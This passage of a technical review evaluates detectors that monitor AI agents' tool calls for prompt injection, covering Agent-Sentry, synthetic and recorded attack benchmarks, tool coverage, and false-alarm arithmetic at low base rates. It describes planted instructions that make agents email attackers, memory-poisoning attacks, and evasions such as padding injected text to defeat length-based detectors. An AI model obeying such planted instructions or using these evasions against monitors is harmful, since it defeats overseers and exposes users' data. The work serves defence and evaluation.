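*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026) departs further from the smart-home method by training on real prompt injections as well as benign traces. Its detector uses the source of each argument in a tool call, which is the information that would have distinguished the two afternoons with the plumber. The agent has to report whether it took a value from the user's request or from the result of another tool, and Agent-Sentry checks some of these reports against the text.

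Agent-Sentry decides in up to three stages:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that a call is malicious from 17 features, such as the preceding tools and the share of arguments from untrusted sources. It allows the call if the probability is below 0.33 and blocks it from 0.66 upwards. Calls in between go to the second stage.
2. An allowlist contains recipients, account numbers and similar values from benign sessions. Agent-Sentry allows the call if these values are familiar and come from a trusted source.
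3. A language model compares the remaining calls with the user's request and makes the final decision.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to delete a calendar event, but a planted instruction makes it try to email a colleague. Her address is on the allowlist because other users legitimately write to her. Agent-Sentry still passes the call to the language model because the address came from an untrusted tool result, and the model blocks it because the user never asked for an email.

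According to the paper's formula, the second stage allows any call that has no arguments. This matters in smart homes, where a household may have a script that unlocks the front door and takes no arguments. If the classifier were unsure about a call to that script, Agent-Sentry would allow it without consulting the language model.

Sequeira and colleagues tested Agent-Sentry with seven agents for tasks such as banking, travel and shopping. They used 3,299 benign traces and 2,081 traces with successful attacks. Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8 percent of the attacks and wrongly stopped 3.6 percent of the benign traces. A second version, which replaces the trained classifier with combinations of simple rules, wrongly stopped 10.7 percent of the benign traces.

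The learned stages mainly save time. On its own, the language model wrongly stopped only 2.0 percent of benign traces and blocked 95.4 percent of attacks, but it added 2.4 seconds to each trace, while the full system added 0.07 seconds. It also depended on a carefully tuned prompt, and with a simpler one it wrongly stopped 18 percent of benign traces and missed about a quarter of the attacks.

Agent-Sentry did much worse on tasks from outside its training data. On the original tasks of two public benchmarks, the version with the trained classifier stopped 36 percent of benign traces and the version with rules stopped 21 percent. According to Sequeira and colleagues, this is because these tasks include new sequences of tools and their users often leave all the details to a file, as in "pay the bill in this document". The account number then comes from an untrusted source even when nothing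 is wrong.

In the Agent-Sentry abstract, Sequeira and colleagues report much better results on the same benchmarks, with 95.1 percent of benign traces allowed and 94.3 percent of attacks blocked. For these results, they tested on the same traces they had used to fit the rules and the allowlist. When they tested on separate traces, Agent-Sentry allowed 87.1 percent of benign traces, so its false-positive rate rose from 4.9 to 12.9 percent.

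### Which agents are regular enough

The table gives the false-positive rates as shares of whole sessions or tasks, so they can't be compared with ARGUS's rate of 0.03 percent, which is a share of single events.

| Detector | Training data | Benign test traces | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis, clinic | Benign traces | 300 | 3% (implied) |
| TraceAegis, procurement | Benign traces | 300 | 7% (implied) |
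| Praetor | Benign traces | 100 | 2% |
| Trajectory Guard | Benign traces, with anomalies to set the threshold | 1,000 | 5% (implied) |
| Skynet | Benign traces and damaged copies | 562 | 0.9% |
| Agent-Sentry, similar tasks | Benign and attacked traces | 3,299 | 3.6% |
| Agent-Sentry, new tasks | Benign and attacked traces | 126 | 36% |

Dang recommends Praetor only for agents with one narrow job and a small, stable set of tools, and the results support this restriction. Attacks succeeded 2.2 percent of the time in the structured scenarios, 8.6 percent against a travel planner with 32 tools, and 12.6 percent against a research agent with 64. More varied work produces more permitted transitions, which gives an attacker more to choose from.

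The kind of work an agent does matters as well as the number of tools. Sequeira and colleagues found that their detector stopped 0.6 percent of benign traces from an office assistant but 8.2 percent from an agent that works on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The GitHub agent often has to take values from text written by strangers, so its normal work looks more like an attack.

The order of an agent's steps may be fairly regular even when its work varies. *Automata from Agent Traces* reduces each of twelve public datasets to an automaton with between 7 and 43 states. These automata scored at least 0.997 out of 1 at reproducing new traces from the same datasets. But this score measures only whether an automaton accepts normal traces, so one that accepted every possible sequence would score 1 without detecting anything.

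A regular order of actions is also little help in detecting attacks that follow the same order, as the planted instruction in the plumber example does. A detector can catch these only if the actions' arguments are predictable too, or at least traceable to a source.

Agents for clinic triage, purchase requests and customer tickets are good candidates for a learned profile because they have few tools, a settled order of steps and arguments that mostly come from known lists. A home assistant only partly meets these conditions, because it controls a limited set of devices but receives open-ended requests. A coding agent that works mostly through a shell, or a general assistant that gets a new kind of task every day, is a poor candidate.

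An operator can test this before investing in a detector by holding back a fifth of an agent's benign traces and counting how many contain a transition that is absent from the rest. If a tenth of the held-back traces still do after months of logging, a detector like Praetor will block a step in about a tenth of the agent's legitimate sessions, even before its guards check any arguments.

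## What happens when tools and tasks are new

Some agents would fail this test no matter how long an operator logged their actions, because their users keep asking for new things. A detector that judges actions by past behaviour then has little to compare the new actions with.

### When no context occurs twice

Take an invented small home with a front-door lock, a door sensor, a presence sensor, three motion sensors and four lamps, each with two states. It also has a heating system with three settings and a thermometer whose readings fall into ten buckets. The number of possible states is

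2¹⁰ × 3 × 10 = 30,720.

If the home produces 3,000 events a day, a week of training data contains 21,000 events, fewer than the number of possible states.

A file name of eight lower-case letters, which is just one argument of one tool, has 26⁸ possible values, or about 209 billion. That is nearly seven million times as many as the whole home has states. The text of an email has far more possible values, and so does the user's request, which is part of the context.

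A large number of possibilities does no harm if the same few keep coming back, as they do in a home with settled routines. The trouble starts when they don't. A detector that counts past events estimates

p(action | context) = N(action, context) / N(context),

where N is the number of times something occurred in the log. For a request that has never occurred before, this is 0/0, which has no value. For a request that occurred once, the estimate is either 0 or 1, depending on what the agent happened to do that time.

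Real logs contain both repetition and novelty. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analysed 24 hours of production data from an agent that searches the web to answer questions. Of the distinct search queries, 27 percent recurred in other sessions, and these made up 67 percent of the 373,678 searches. About a third of the searches therefore used a query that no other session used that day. For an office agent that fetches web pages, 36 percent of fetches used an address that did not recur. A longer log would contain more repeats, but these figures cover only one argument, the query or the address, and a full context that includes the user's request and the agent's earlier steps would recur much less often.

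The detector has to pool contexts that are similar but not identical. Suppose someone asks an office assistant to "send the March figures to our new accountant", and the assistant emails a spreadsheet to an outside address. The log holds 40 earlier sessions about the company's figures, and the assistant emailed an outside address in one of them. If the detector groups sessions by subject, the action has a probability of 1/40, or 0.025. The log also holds 60 sessions in which a user asked the assistant to send something to a named person, and the assistant emailed an outside address in 45 of them. If the detector groups sessions by type of instruction instead, the same action has a probability of 45/60, or 0.75.

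A detector that flags anything below 0.05 raises an alarm with one grouping and not with the other, even though the log and the action are the same. Smart-home detectors also make such choices, for example when ARGUS treats 18.2 and 18.9 °C as the same reading, but these matter little. For the accountant's email, a good grouping has to reflect what the user would approve of, which is what the detector was supposed to infer from the log.

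### A new tool, a new task or a new environment

New situations differ in how much of the old data remains useful. If a household adds a script that opens the garage, the detector has no data on past calls to that tool. If a resident who has only asked for lights and music asks the agent to prepare the house for a guest, the task is new but the tools may all be familiar. If a company buys a detector that its maker trained elsewhere, the whole environment is new, including the tools, users, normal workflows and perhaps the attacks.

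Many new tools are available to agents. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked 177,000 public tools for agents up to February 2026. A tool can also keep its name while its function changes. *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (2026) lists as an open question how to define a frequent pattern when the set of tools "grows, shrinks, and changes meaning during deployment".

Abbasi and colleagues tested all three situations with one set of detectors. They first audited eleven evaluations of detectors for agent traces, including those of TraceAegis, Praetor, Trajectory Guard, Skynet, TrajAD, Agent-Sentry and Zavrak's detector. In the test sets that mixed benign and abnormal cases, attacks or other anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the samples, and no evaluation varied this share. Six of the eleven evaluations had no test on data from a second source, and the other five had only a limited one.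 The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed some detectors.

### The two sets of traces

*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) provides 12,536 synthetic traces of agents that handle email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. Each of the five domains has its own 50 task templates and 20 to 23 tools (103 tools in total). The language model Llama 3.3 70B wrote each trace in one go, including the tool results, so no tool ever ran.

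The traces fall into four groups:

- In 4,000 benign traces, the agent simply does its task.
- In 5,536 attacked traces, the agent reads a planted instruction and follows it. It may serve the attacker from then on, recover after one or two steps, or slip a single harmful step into its normal work.
- In 1,500 failed attacks, the agent reads a planted instruction and refuses it.
- In 1,500 "hard negatives", harmless content resembles an attack.

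In one attacked trace, a user wants to apply for a loan and know the fees. The fee lookup result includes a made-up policy that requires sending sensitive information to an outside address for approval, and the agent registers that address as a payment recipient. In one hard negative, an email thread mentions forwarding a document to an audit address, and the summary the agent sends to colleagues mentions paying a vendor $5,000. But the audit address belongs to the user's company, and the agent does only what the user asked.

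AgentDojo, the other benchmark, provides recordings of real language models working in simulated office, travel, banking and chat applications. Abbasi and colleagues used runs of five models from 2024 and early 2025. After removing runs with fewer than two tool calls, they had 392 benign runs, 2,294 in which the attack achieved its goal, and 4,987 in which it failed. One model, GPT-4o, produced 81 percent of the successful attacks. Only seven of AgentDojo's 67 tools also occur in AgentDrift.

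### Six detectors

- The *behaviour model* uses ten features that do not name any tool, such as the number of calls, the number of different tools and the average length of their results.
- The *tool-count model* uses the same ten features and how often the agent called each tool. Both of these models are logistic regressions, which add up a weighted contribution from each feature.
- The *sequence model* is a GRU, the type of network in ARGUS. It processes the tool names in order and also uses the ten features.
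- The *embedding model* converts the name, arguments and result of each call into an embedding. Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description of a detector called DriftNet.
- The *word model* weighs the words and word pairs in the entire text of the trace.
- *AlignmentCheck* is an LLM monitor released by Meta. It receives the user's request and the agent's actions, but not the results of the tools.

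The first five were trained on both labelled attacks and harmless traces, unlike ARGUS, which was trained only on harmless ones. Their thresholds were low enough to flag 80 percent of the attacks in the training data. AlignmentCheck was not trained on either benchmark and outputs its own verdict on each action. Abbasi and colleagues ran it with two language models, Llama 3.3 70B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5.

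### When the tools are unfamiliar

Tool coverage measures how many of an agent's calls use a tool that the detector has met before:

tool coverage = (test calls whose tool occurs in the benign training traces) / (all test calls)

Coverage is measured per call, but operators deal with whole sessions. At 95 percent coverage, a session of ten calls has about a 40 percent chance of containing at least one new tool (1 − 0.95¹⁰), if the new tools are spread evenly. If they cluster in a few sessions, fewer sessions contain one.

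New tasks alone had little effect on detection. On 35 AgentDrift tasks absent from the training data, the AUROC of the tool-count model rose by 0.023 and that of the sequence model fell by 0.020, both within the margin of error. Zavrak, by contrast, found a sharp drop for metadata on separate tasks. In AgentDrift, all tasks in a domain share the same tools, so the training data still covered 100 percent of the tools.

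Abbasi and colleagues then hid the names of randomly chosen tools in the test data, which lowers coverage and changes nothing else. The table compares the two extremes.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Tool-count model | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
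| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |
| Sequence model with dropout | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

When all tools are known, the sequence model performs best, followed by the tool-count model and then the behaviour model. When no tools are known, the order is reversed. Both crossings occur between 78 and 48 percent coverage. At 48 percent, the tool-count model scored 0.825, practically the same as the behaviour model. An operator who picked the best detector in a test with familiar tools could therefore end up with the worst one after replacing the agent's tools.

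The order also reversed when the researchers trained the detectors on four of AgentDrift's domains and tested them on the fifth. The tool-count model ranked below the behaviour model in all five domains, and the sequence model ranked below both. But when they left out one application at a time in AgentDojo, the tool-count model did not consistently fall behind. The reversal is therefore well established for AgentDrift, whose domains share no tools, but not for agents in general.

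### An input that never occurred in training

The reversal comes mainly from how the detectors represent an unknown tool. In the tool-count model, a trace with only unknown tools has a count of zero for every known tool, which never happened in training. The zeros add a constant to the score that multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by between five and seven. Because every such trace gets the same constant, it causes false alarms without affecting the ranking. The ranking gets worse because training fitted the weights of the ten behavioural features for use with the tool counts, and those weights work less well alone.

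The sequence model represents each tool by a list of numbers learned during training, and uses one spare list for all unknown tools. No training trace contains an unknown tool, so the model never learns suitable numbers for that list. ARGUS has a similar weakness because it reserves the value 0 for device states absent from its training data.

Dropout is a simple remedy. During training, Abbasi and colleagues replaced each tool name with the marker for an unknown tool 20 percent of the time, so that the sequence model had to learn to score traces with missing names. This did not hurt performance when all tools were known, and it kept the false-positive rate low when none were. With dropout, the sequence model again performed as well as the tool-count model.

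Dropout did not restore the sequence model's advantage over the behaviour model. In each of the five unfamiliar domains, the sequence model with dropout still had a lower AUROC, by between 0.006 and 0.061. This makes sense, because a sequence of unknown tools contains no information about which tools were used.

The embedding model avoids the problem because it treats a tool's name as text. A new tool called "forward message" can have an embedding close to that of "send email". The model's AUROC stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 in the unfamiliar domains. However, its threshold did not transfer well. The false-positive rate rose from 0.1 percent to between 5 and 11 percent in three domains, and recall fell to 35 and 62 percent in the other two. An operator would have to check the threshold on local data even with a detector that can represent new tools.

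The behaviour model's stability is also less reassuring than it looks, because the model depends heavily on the length of tool results. These are shorter in AgentDrift's attacked traces, even at steps before the attack, probably because of how Llama wrote them. An attacker who plants text in a result also controls its length. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to each planted instruction, recall fell from 77 to 3 percent for the tool-count model, which uses the same features, and from 68 percent to zero for the sequence model. They did not test whether an agent would still follow the longer instructions.

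### From one benchmark to another

To test the detectors in a new environment, Abbasi and colleagues trained them on AgentDrift and applied them to AgentDojo, where tool coverage was 7.5 percent. For comparison, they also trained the detectors on some AgentDojo tasks and tested them on others. All values are AUROCs.

| Detector | AgentDrift only | From AgentDrift to AgentDojo | AgentDojo only |
|---|---|---|---|
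| Behaviour model | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Tool-count model | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Embedding model | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word model | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama (untrained) | 0.856 | 0.930 | – |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude (untrained) | 0.817 | 0.934 | – |

No detector trained on AgentDrift did better than guessing on AgentDojo. The tool-count model flagged 22 percent of benign traces and 22 percent of successful attacks. The last column shows that the attacks in AgentDojo are not especially hard to detect, so the detectors must have learned something on AgentDrift that did not apply elsewhere.

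The researchers found that the word model's near-perfect scores came from recognising how each benchmark's makers produced their attacks, and a real attacker can use different words. In AgentDrift, the text "2026" appears in 74 percent of the benign training traces but in only 5 percent of the attacked ones, and many other words differ in the same way. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases appears in 99.6 percent of the successful attacks and in none of the benign traces. A rule that searched for these phrases had an AUROC of 0.998.

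The two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and definitions of a successful attack, and one is synthetic while the other consists of recordings. The experiment can't show which of these differences caused the failure. It also tested only one pair of benchmarks in one direction.

AlignmentCheck did far better on AgentDojo, with either language model. This may be because it checks whether an action serves the user's request, which it can do with any set of tools, but the study was not designed to prove this. Meta had also evaluated AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo and may have improved its instructions with that benchmark in mind. AlignmentCheck depends on meaningful tool names. With all names hidden, the Llama version's AUROC on AgentDrift fell from 0.856 to 0.765.

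### Precision when one session in fifty is an attack

About half of the AgentDrift test traces are attacks, far more than an operator would expect, so Abbasi and colleagues calculated the precision if only 2 percent of sessions were attacks. The trained detectors in this table use thresholds from their training data, and AlignmentCheck uses its own verdicts.

| Detector | Test data | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% attacks |
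|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | AgentDrift | 80% | 28% | 5.4% |
| Tool-count model | AgentDrift | 77% | 19% | 7.6% |
| Sequence model | AgentDrift | 68% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Word model | AgentDrift | 76% | 0% | 100% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama | AgentDrift | 85% | 22% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude | AgentDrift | 87% | 31% | 5.4% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama | AgentDojo | 90% | 17% | 9.6% |
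| AlignmentCheck with Claude | AgentDojo | 88% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Despite its AUROC of 0.879, the tool-count model would raise about 12 false alarms for every real attack it caught. Only the word model would raise more true alarms than false ones, and it would do so by recognising AgentDrift's templates.

Precision also depends on how many of the agent's harmless sessions resemble attacks. The tool-count model flagged 12 percent of the ordinary harmless traces but 39 percent of the hard negatives, which are harmless traces that resemble attacks. If 2 percent of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 11.7 percent if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9 percent if they were all hard negatives. An agent that mostly handles invoices and password resets would be closer to the lower figure.

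Results on one benchmark can be a poor guide to results on another. AlignmentCheck with Claude had a false-positive rate of 3.8 percent on AgentDojo and 31 percent on AgentDrift, which includes the hard negatives. Some of the false alarms on AgentDojo were cases where Claude refused to answer, which the researchers counted as alarms. Without these, the rate was 2.8 percent. Claude also distinguished well between attempted and successful attacks, flagging only 6 percent of the unsuccessful ones, compared with 21 percent for Llama.

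### Agents that rarely meet anything new

Many agents may never face such conditions. A clinic's triage agent, for example, keeps 100 percent tool coverage until a developer changes its tools. The clinic can train a detector on that agent alone, so the detector doesn't also need to work in a bank. For such an agent, the failure to transfer between benchmarks would matter little, and the results for familiar tools would be the relevant ones.

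Some evidence suggests that such agents are common. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 16 of 20 case studies used predefined workflows. One agent always checks a patient's insurance coverage, then whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then the risks. In the accompanying survey, 68 percent of deployed agents carried out fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene. Teams chose these restrictions to make their agents more reliable, but a predictable sequence of steps also helps a detector. However, the data are a year old, and agents can now work alone for much longer.

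Dang also supports keeping one profile per agent. With 5,000 benign traces instead of 500, the share of benign tasks that failed because Praetor blocked a call dropped from 2.0 to 0.2 percent, while attacks succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. This suggests that a narrow agent has a limited number of unusual but legitimate sequences.

Changing tools is still disruptive, even for a narrow agent. When Dang replaced a fifth of the agent's tools, 24 percent of benign tasks failed. Adding 350 human-approved sequences reduced this to 3.8 percent. Dang estimates that an analyst would need 90 seconds for each approval, or 8.75 hours in total. This is manageable if the tools change once a year, but not if they change every week.

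Operators can make an agent more predictable by changing its configuration. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) examined 21 runs of similar tasks in which agents had the same GitHub tools. Six runs used only those tools, six used only the shell, six used both, and three used no tools. Telling the agent which interface to use made little difference. When the researchers removed the credentials for the alternative route, all 25 recorded command-line runs kept to the command line. The study covered several agent programs and language models, so a single agent would probably vary less than these runs did.

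The field data for coding agents are less encouraging. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Of nearly two million tool calls, more than 45 percent were shell commands, and only 1.4 percent went to tools that users had added through MCP. Agents doing office work can rely even more heavily on running code. In *APEX-Harm* (2026), a benchmark that attacks agents in shared workspaces, 88 percent of 8,700 tool calls ran code.

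Tool coverage would be close to 100 percent for such agents, but everything new would be in the text of the commands. High coverage is therefore encouraging only for agents whose tools each do one specific thing.

An operator could also keep a separate profile for each type of task instead of each agent, but many prompts might not fit any type. Baumann and colleagues grouped about 63,000 of the developers' prompts by meaning and found 20 groups, which covered 48 percent of the prompts and left 52 percent in no group. The method excluded groups of fewer than 520 prompts, so some of the remainder may consist of smaller types of task, and one company's developers may be more alike than the hundreds of strangers in this data. But a smaller group provides fewer traces for learning what is normal, and a prompt that belongs to no group has no profile.

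## How many alarms are false when attacks are rare

A detector with an accurate model of an agent's tools and habits can still raise mostly false alarms, because nearly every action it checks is harmless. With so many harmless actions, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than there are attacks.

### Precision depends on the base rate

Suppose a detector checks N events and a share π of them, the base rate, are attacks. It catches π × N × TPR attacks, where TPR is the true-positive rate, another name for recall. It also raises (1 − π) × N × FPR false alarms, where FPR is the false-positive rate. Dividing the real alarms by all alarms gives the precision, and N cancels out:

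precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

For half of the alarms to be real, the two terms in the denominator must be equal. When attacks are rare, 1 − π is close to 1, so the false-positive rate must be about π × TPR. If one event in 10,000 is an attack, even a detector that catches every attack can raise at most about one false alarm per 10,000 benign events if half of its alarms are to be real.

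If a medical test is right for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill. Most people guess a much higher number because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000) applied this reasoning to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*.

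Axelsson then imagines a network with a couple of dozen users that produces a million log records a day. Every ten records form one event, and two of the 100,000 daily events are intrusions. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector with perfect recall has a precision of 66 percent. Reducing its recall to 70 percent lowers its precision only to 58 percent. But with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the detector raises 100 false alarms a day, and its precision is about 2 percent even with perfect recall. The anomaly detectors whose published results Axelsson found had false-positive rates at least ten times higher than the target of 1 in 100,000.

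Benchmarks hide this effect because they contain so many attacks. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, reject the F1 score for this reason and report recall at a false-positive rate of at most 10 percent. That is a better measure, but 10 percent is a high limit. If 1 percent of sessions were attacks, a monitor at that limit would have a precision of only 9 percent, even with perfect recall. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agent monitors, uses the formula above to recalculate precision for a realistic base rate. For the tool-count model that Abbasi and colleagues tested, precision drops from 7.6 to 0.4 percent if the share of attacks falls from 2 to 0.1 percent.

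### A million tool calls a day

In a hypothetical example, a company's agents make a million tool calls a day, 100 of which are malicious. The company's detector catches 90 of the 100, and an analyst needs one minute to review each alarm.

| False-positive rate per call | False alarms a day | All alarms a day | Precision | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 300 | 390 | 23% | 6.5 hours |
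| 1% | 9,999 | 10,089 | 0.9% | 168 hours |
| 5% | 49,995 | 50,085 | 0.2% | 835 hours |

ARGUS has the lowest false-alarm rate, which meant about one false alarm a day in a busy home. In this company, the same rate would keep one analyst busy for most of the day. A rate of 1 percent would require 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts, who would review about 112 alarms for every real attack.

The company's base rate is a guess, and real operators rarely know theirs. With ten malicious calls a day instead of 100, precision would drop from 23 percent to 3 percent, even at the lowest false-positive rate.

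Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, explain why anomaly detectors struggle to reach low false-positive rates. Machine learning is good at recognising things similar to what it has already seen. A spam filter, for instance, learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail. A detector trained only on normal behaviour needs a "closed world", where its examples cover everything normal. Network traffic varies far too much for that, and so does the work of most general-purpose agents. Mistakes also matter more than in many other uses of machine learning, such as book recommendations, where a wrong suggestion loses the shop little. Every false alarm takes up an analyst's time.

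Analysts may also stop paying attention to the alarms. Axelsson knew of no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power station and paper mill operators suggested that most would lose faith in a system well before half of its alarms were false.

Some direct evidence now comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user to approve each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which one permission prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

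The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also uses the result to promote its automatic alternative, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Still, the drop during a session is what one would expect if people stop reading prompts that are nearly always harmless. Trained security analysts would probably do better but would face the same problem.

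### Small error rates in long sessions

Axelsson's network has 100,000 events a day only because Axelsson decided that ten records make one event. For an agent, the unit could be a tool call or a whole session. If false alarms are independent of one another, a benign session with n calls raises at least one with probability

1 − (1 − FPR)ⁿ.

Suppose the company's million calls come from 20,000 sessions of 50 calls each, and each of the 100 malicious calls is in a different session. In the table, a session counts as flagged if any of its calls raises an alarm.

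| False-positive rate per call | Benign sessions flagged | All flagged sessions a day | Precision per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 1.5% | 386 | 23% |
| 1% | 39% | 7,954 | 1.2% |
| 5% | 92% | 18,468 | 0.5% |

Counting by session instead of by call changes precision little, because the base rate also rises, from 0.01 percent of calls to 0.5 percent of sessions. But the false-positive rate matters more to users, and a detector that flags 1 percent of harmless calls would interrupt about four in ten harmless sessions. False alarms probably cluster in unusual sessions, so the share of sessions affected would be lower than the formula gives.

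*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe (a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations) on agents under pressure to leak information. At one threshold, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls and flagged 5.5 percent of the calls in sessions where the agent refused to leak. Those sessions had a median of 23 calls, so if the flags were independent, a session of that length would have about a 73 percent chance of containing at least one flag. At a threshold that flagged 0.1 percent of the calls in the refusal sessions, the probe caught 21 percent of the leaks.

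The same arithmetic casts doubt on a claim about Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier blocks risky tool calls instead of asking the user about each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, measured on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. Anthropic later reported that about 10 percent of sessions at Gusto, a software company, included a blocked action, and called this evidence that the classifier was useful. But at 0.4 percent per call, false alarms alone would block an action in about 10 percent of sessions with 26 checked calls. We can't tell how many of the Gusto sessions had a useful block without knowing how long the sessions are and how many of the blocks were correct.

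### When harmless sessions look like attacks

The calculations so far assume that a better detector could reduce false alarms, which is possible only if attacks differ from harmless sessions in the data the detector receives. Leong (2026) studied attacks on an agent's long-term memory that often don't differ from harmless sessions in that data.

In these attacks, the attacker plants a rule in a document, such as an instruction to send all reports to a certain address. The agent saves the rule in its memory. In a later session, it looks up the rule while doing an ordinary task and emails information to the attacker.

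Leong's detector uses the names, order and timing of tool calls but not their contents. It relies mainly on whether the agent reads its memory and then sends an email. In 2,520 sessions with open-source models, a rule that checked for this pattern alone caught 97.9 percent of the 1,919 successful attacks and flagged 40 of the 601 failed ones. The data included no ordinary sessions. A classifier with 19 features reached an AUROC of 0.990, but the data contained only 22 different combinations of feature values, and a lookup table of these combinations also scored 0.990.

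Leong then ran 4,160 benign sessions with 13 models. The agents could store facts such as meeting times and deadlines, and their task was to email their team. The detector flagged every session in which the agent read a stored fact before sending an email, and no others. It flagged 57.6 percent of sessions when the instructions required the agent to consult its memory, and 24.7 percent when this was optional. A quarter of the sessions started with an empty memory, which lowered both rates.

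With a recall of 98 percent, a false-positive rate of 24.7 percent and attacks in 1 percent of sessions, precision is

0.01 × 0.98 / (0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.247) = 3.85 percent,

or 25 false alarms for each real one. At the higher false-positive rate, precision is 1.7 percent.

The models behind these averages differed widely. Several that usually checked their memory before emailing the team had false-positive rates of 76 to 100 percent, while others emailed without checking and never raised an alarm. The rate also depends on the memory tool. GPT-4.1 raised no false alarms when it had to look up facts by their exact names, but when it could search by meaning, it searched before emailing in 33 of 40 benign sessions. An operator who replaced the memory tool could therefore go from almost no false alarms to a great many, even if the attacks stayed the same. The tasks were designed to involve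 memory and email, so the rates would be lower for an agent that seldom uses either.

A stricter threshold would not help because, as in the plumber example, an attack and a harmless session can get the same score when both consist of "read memory, draft email, send email". If a share q of benign sessions has the same trace as the attack, a detector that catches the attack will have a false-positive rate of at least q. More training data would only improve the estimate of q. With q at 24.7 percent and a 1 percent attack rate, precision can't exceed 3.9 percent, even if the detector catches every attack.

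The detector needs information that differs between the two cases, and the email's recipient might provide it. In the sessions above, a check for outside addresses would have worked perfectly, but only because every harmless email went to a colleague. Leong therefore ran 200 sessions in which the agent had a legitimate reason to email a client, supplier or auditor. The agent sent 129 such emails, all to outside recipients by design, so the check flagged every one. When the detector required both an outside recipient and the memory pattern, it still flagged 58 of them, or 45 percent. A list of known clients might reduce this number, but the first email to a new client would still look suspicious.

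The pattern can also be absent from a successful attack. In some systems, the agent searches its memory by calling a tool, and the call appears in the log. In others, the surrounding software searches the memory and inserts the result into the prompt, so there is no call to log. Leong compared the two arrangements using GPT-4.1, with 60 attempts each. With a memory tool, 39 attacks succeeded and the detector flagged all of them. When the software inserted the memory, 57 succeeded and the detector flagged none.

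An attack may leave other traces when the retrieval of the planted rule isn't logged. In another test without that log entry, the agent saved something to memory before emailing the attacker in 24 of 28 successful attacks, but it also saved something to memory in 22 of 33 harmless sessions. An operator could make the missing step visible by requiring every memory search to go through a logged tool, but this would bring back the problem of identical traces.

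In the latest version of the study, Leong withdraws several earlier claims. Leong had recommended the memory pattern as a first filter, followed by a check on recipients, but now concludes that none of the study's configurations is fit for use. Leong also withdraws the results of a test on 965 sessions with newer models, because nobody can reproduce them from the released files.

### Reducing the number of false alarms

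More informative input can reduce false alarms. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested how well language models could identify which of an agent's decisions were important enough to report to the user, given either raw records or structured evidence of what the agent had done. With structured evidence, GLM-5.3's false-positive rate fell from 24 to 16 percent, from 24 to 12 percent and from 36 to 16 percent on three benchmarks, while its recall rose by between 4 and 10 points. The results for GPT-5.6 Luna were mixed, and on one benchmark it still flagged 84 percent of the cases that did not need reporting. Each rate comes from only 50 cases. If one decision in 100 needed reporting, only 6 percent of the decisions GLM-5.3 flagged would be ones that needed it, even at its best false-positive rate.

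The user's request is another useful input. Anthropic's classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions when it was given only the tool calls, without the user's messages, but it also blocked some actions that users had clearly requested.

Checking suspicious calls a second time also reduces false alarms, but it lets more dangerous actions through. Claude Code's classifier first makes a quick decision, then reasons at length about the calls it has flagged. The second stage lowered the false-positive rate from 8.5 to 0.4 percent but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6 to 17 percent. These miss rates come from only 52 real cases, so the true rate after the second stage could plausibly be anywhere between 9 and 30 percent. If one call in 10,000 were dangerous, the second stage would raise precision from 0.1 to 2 percent.

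Grouping alarms spares people from looking at each one. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. In the invented company, grouping by session would reduce 10,089 alarms to 7,954 flagged sessions at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. At a rate of 0.03 percent, grouping would hardly help, because two false alarms would rarely occur in the same session.

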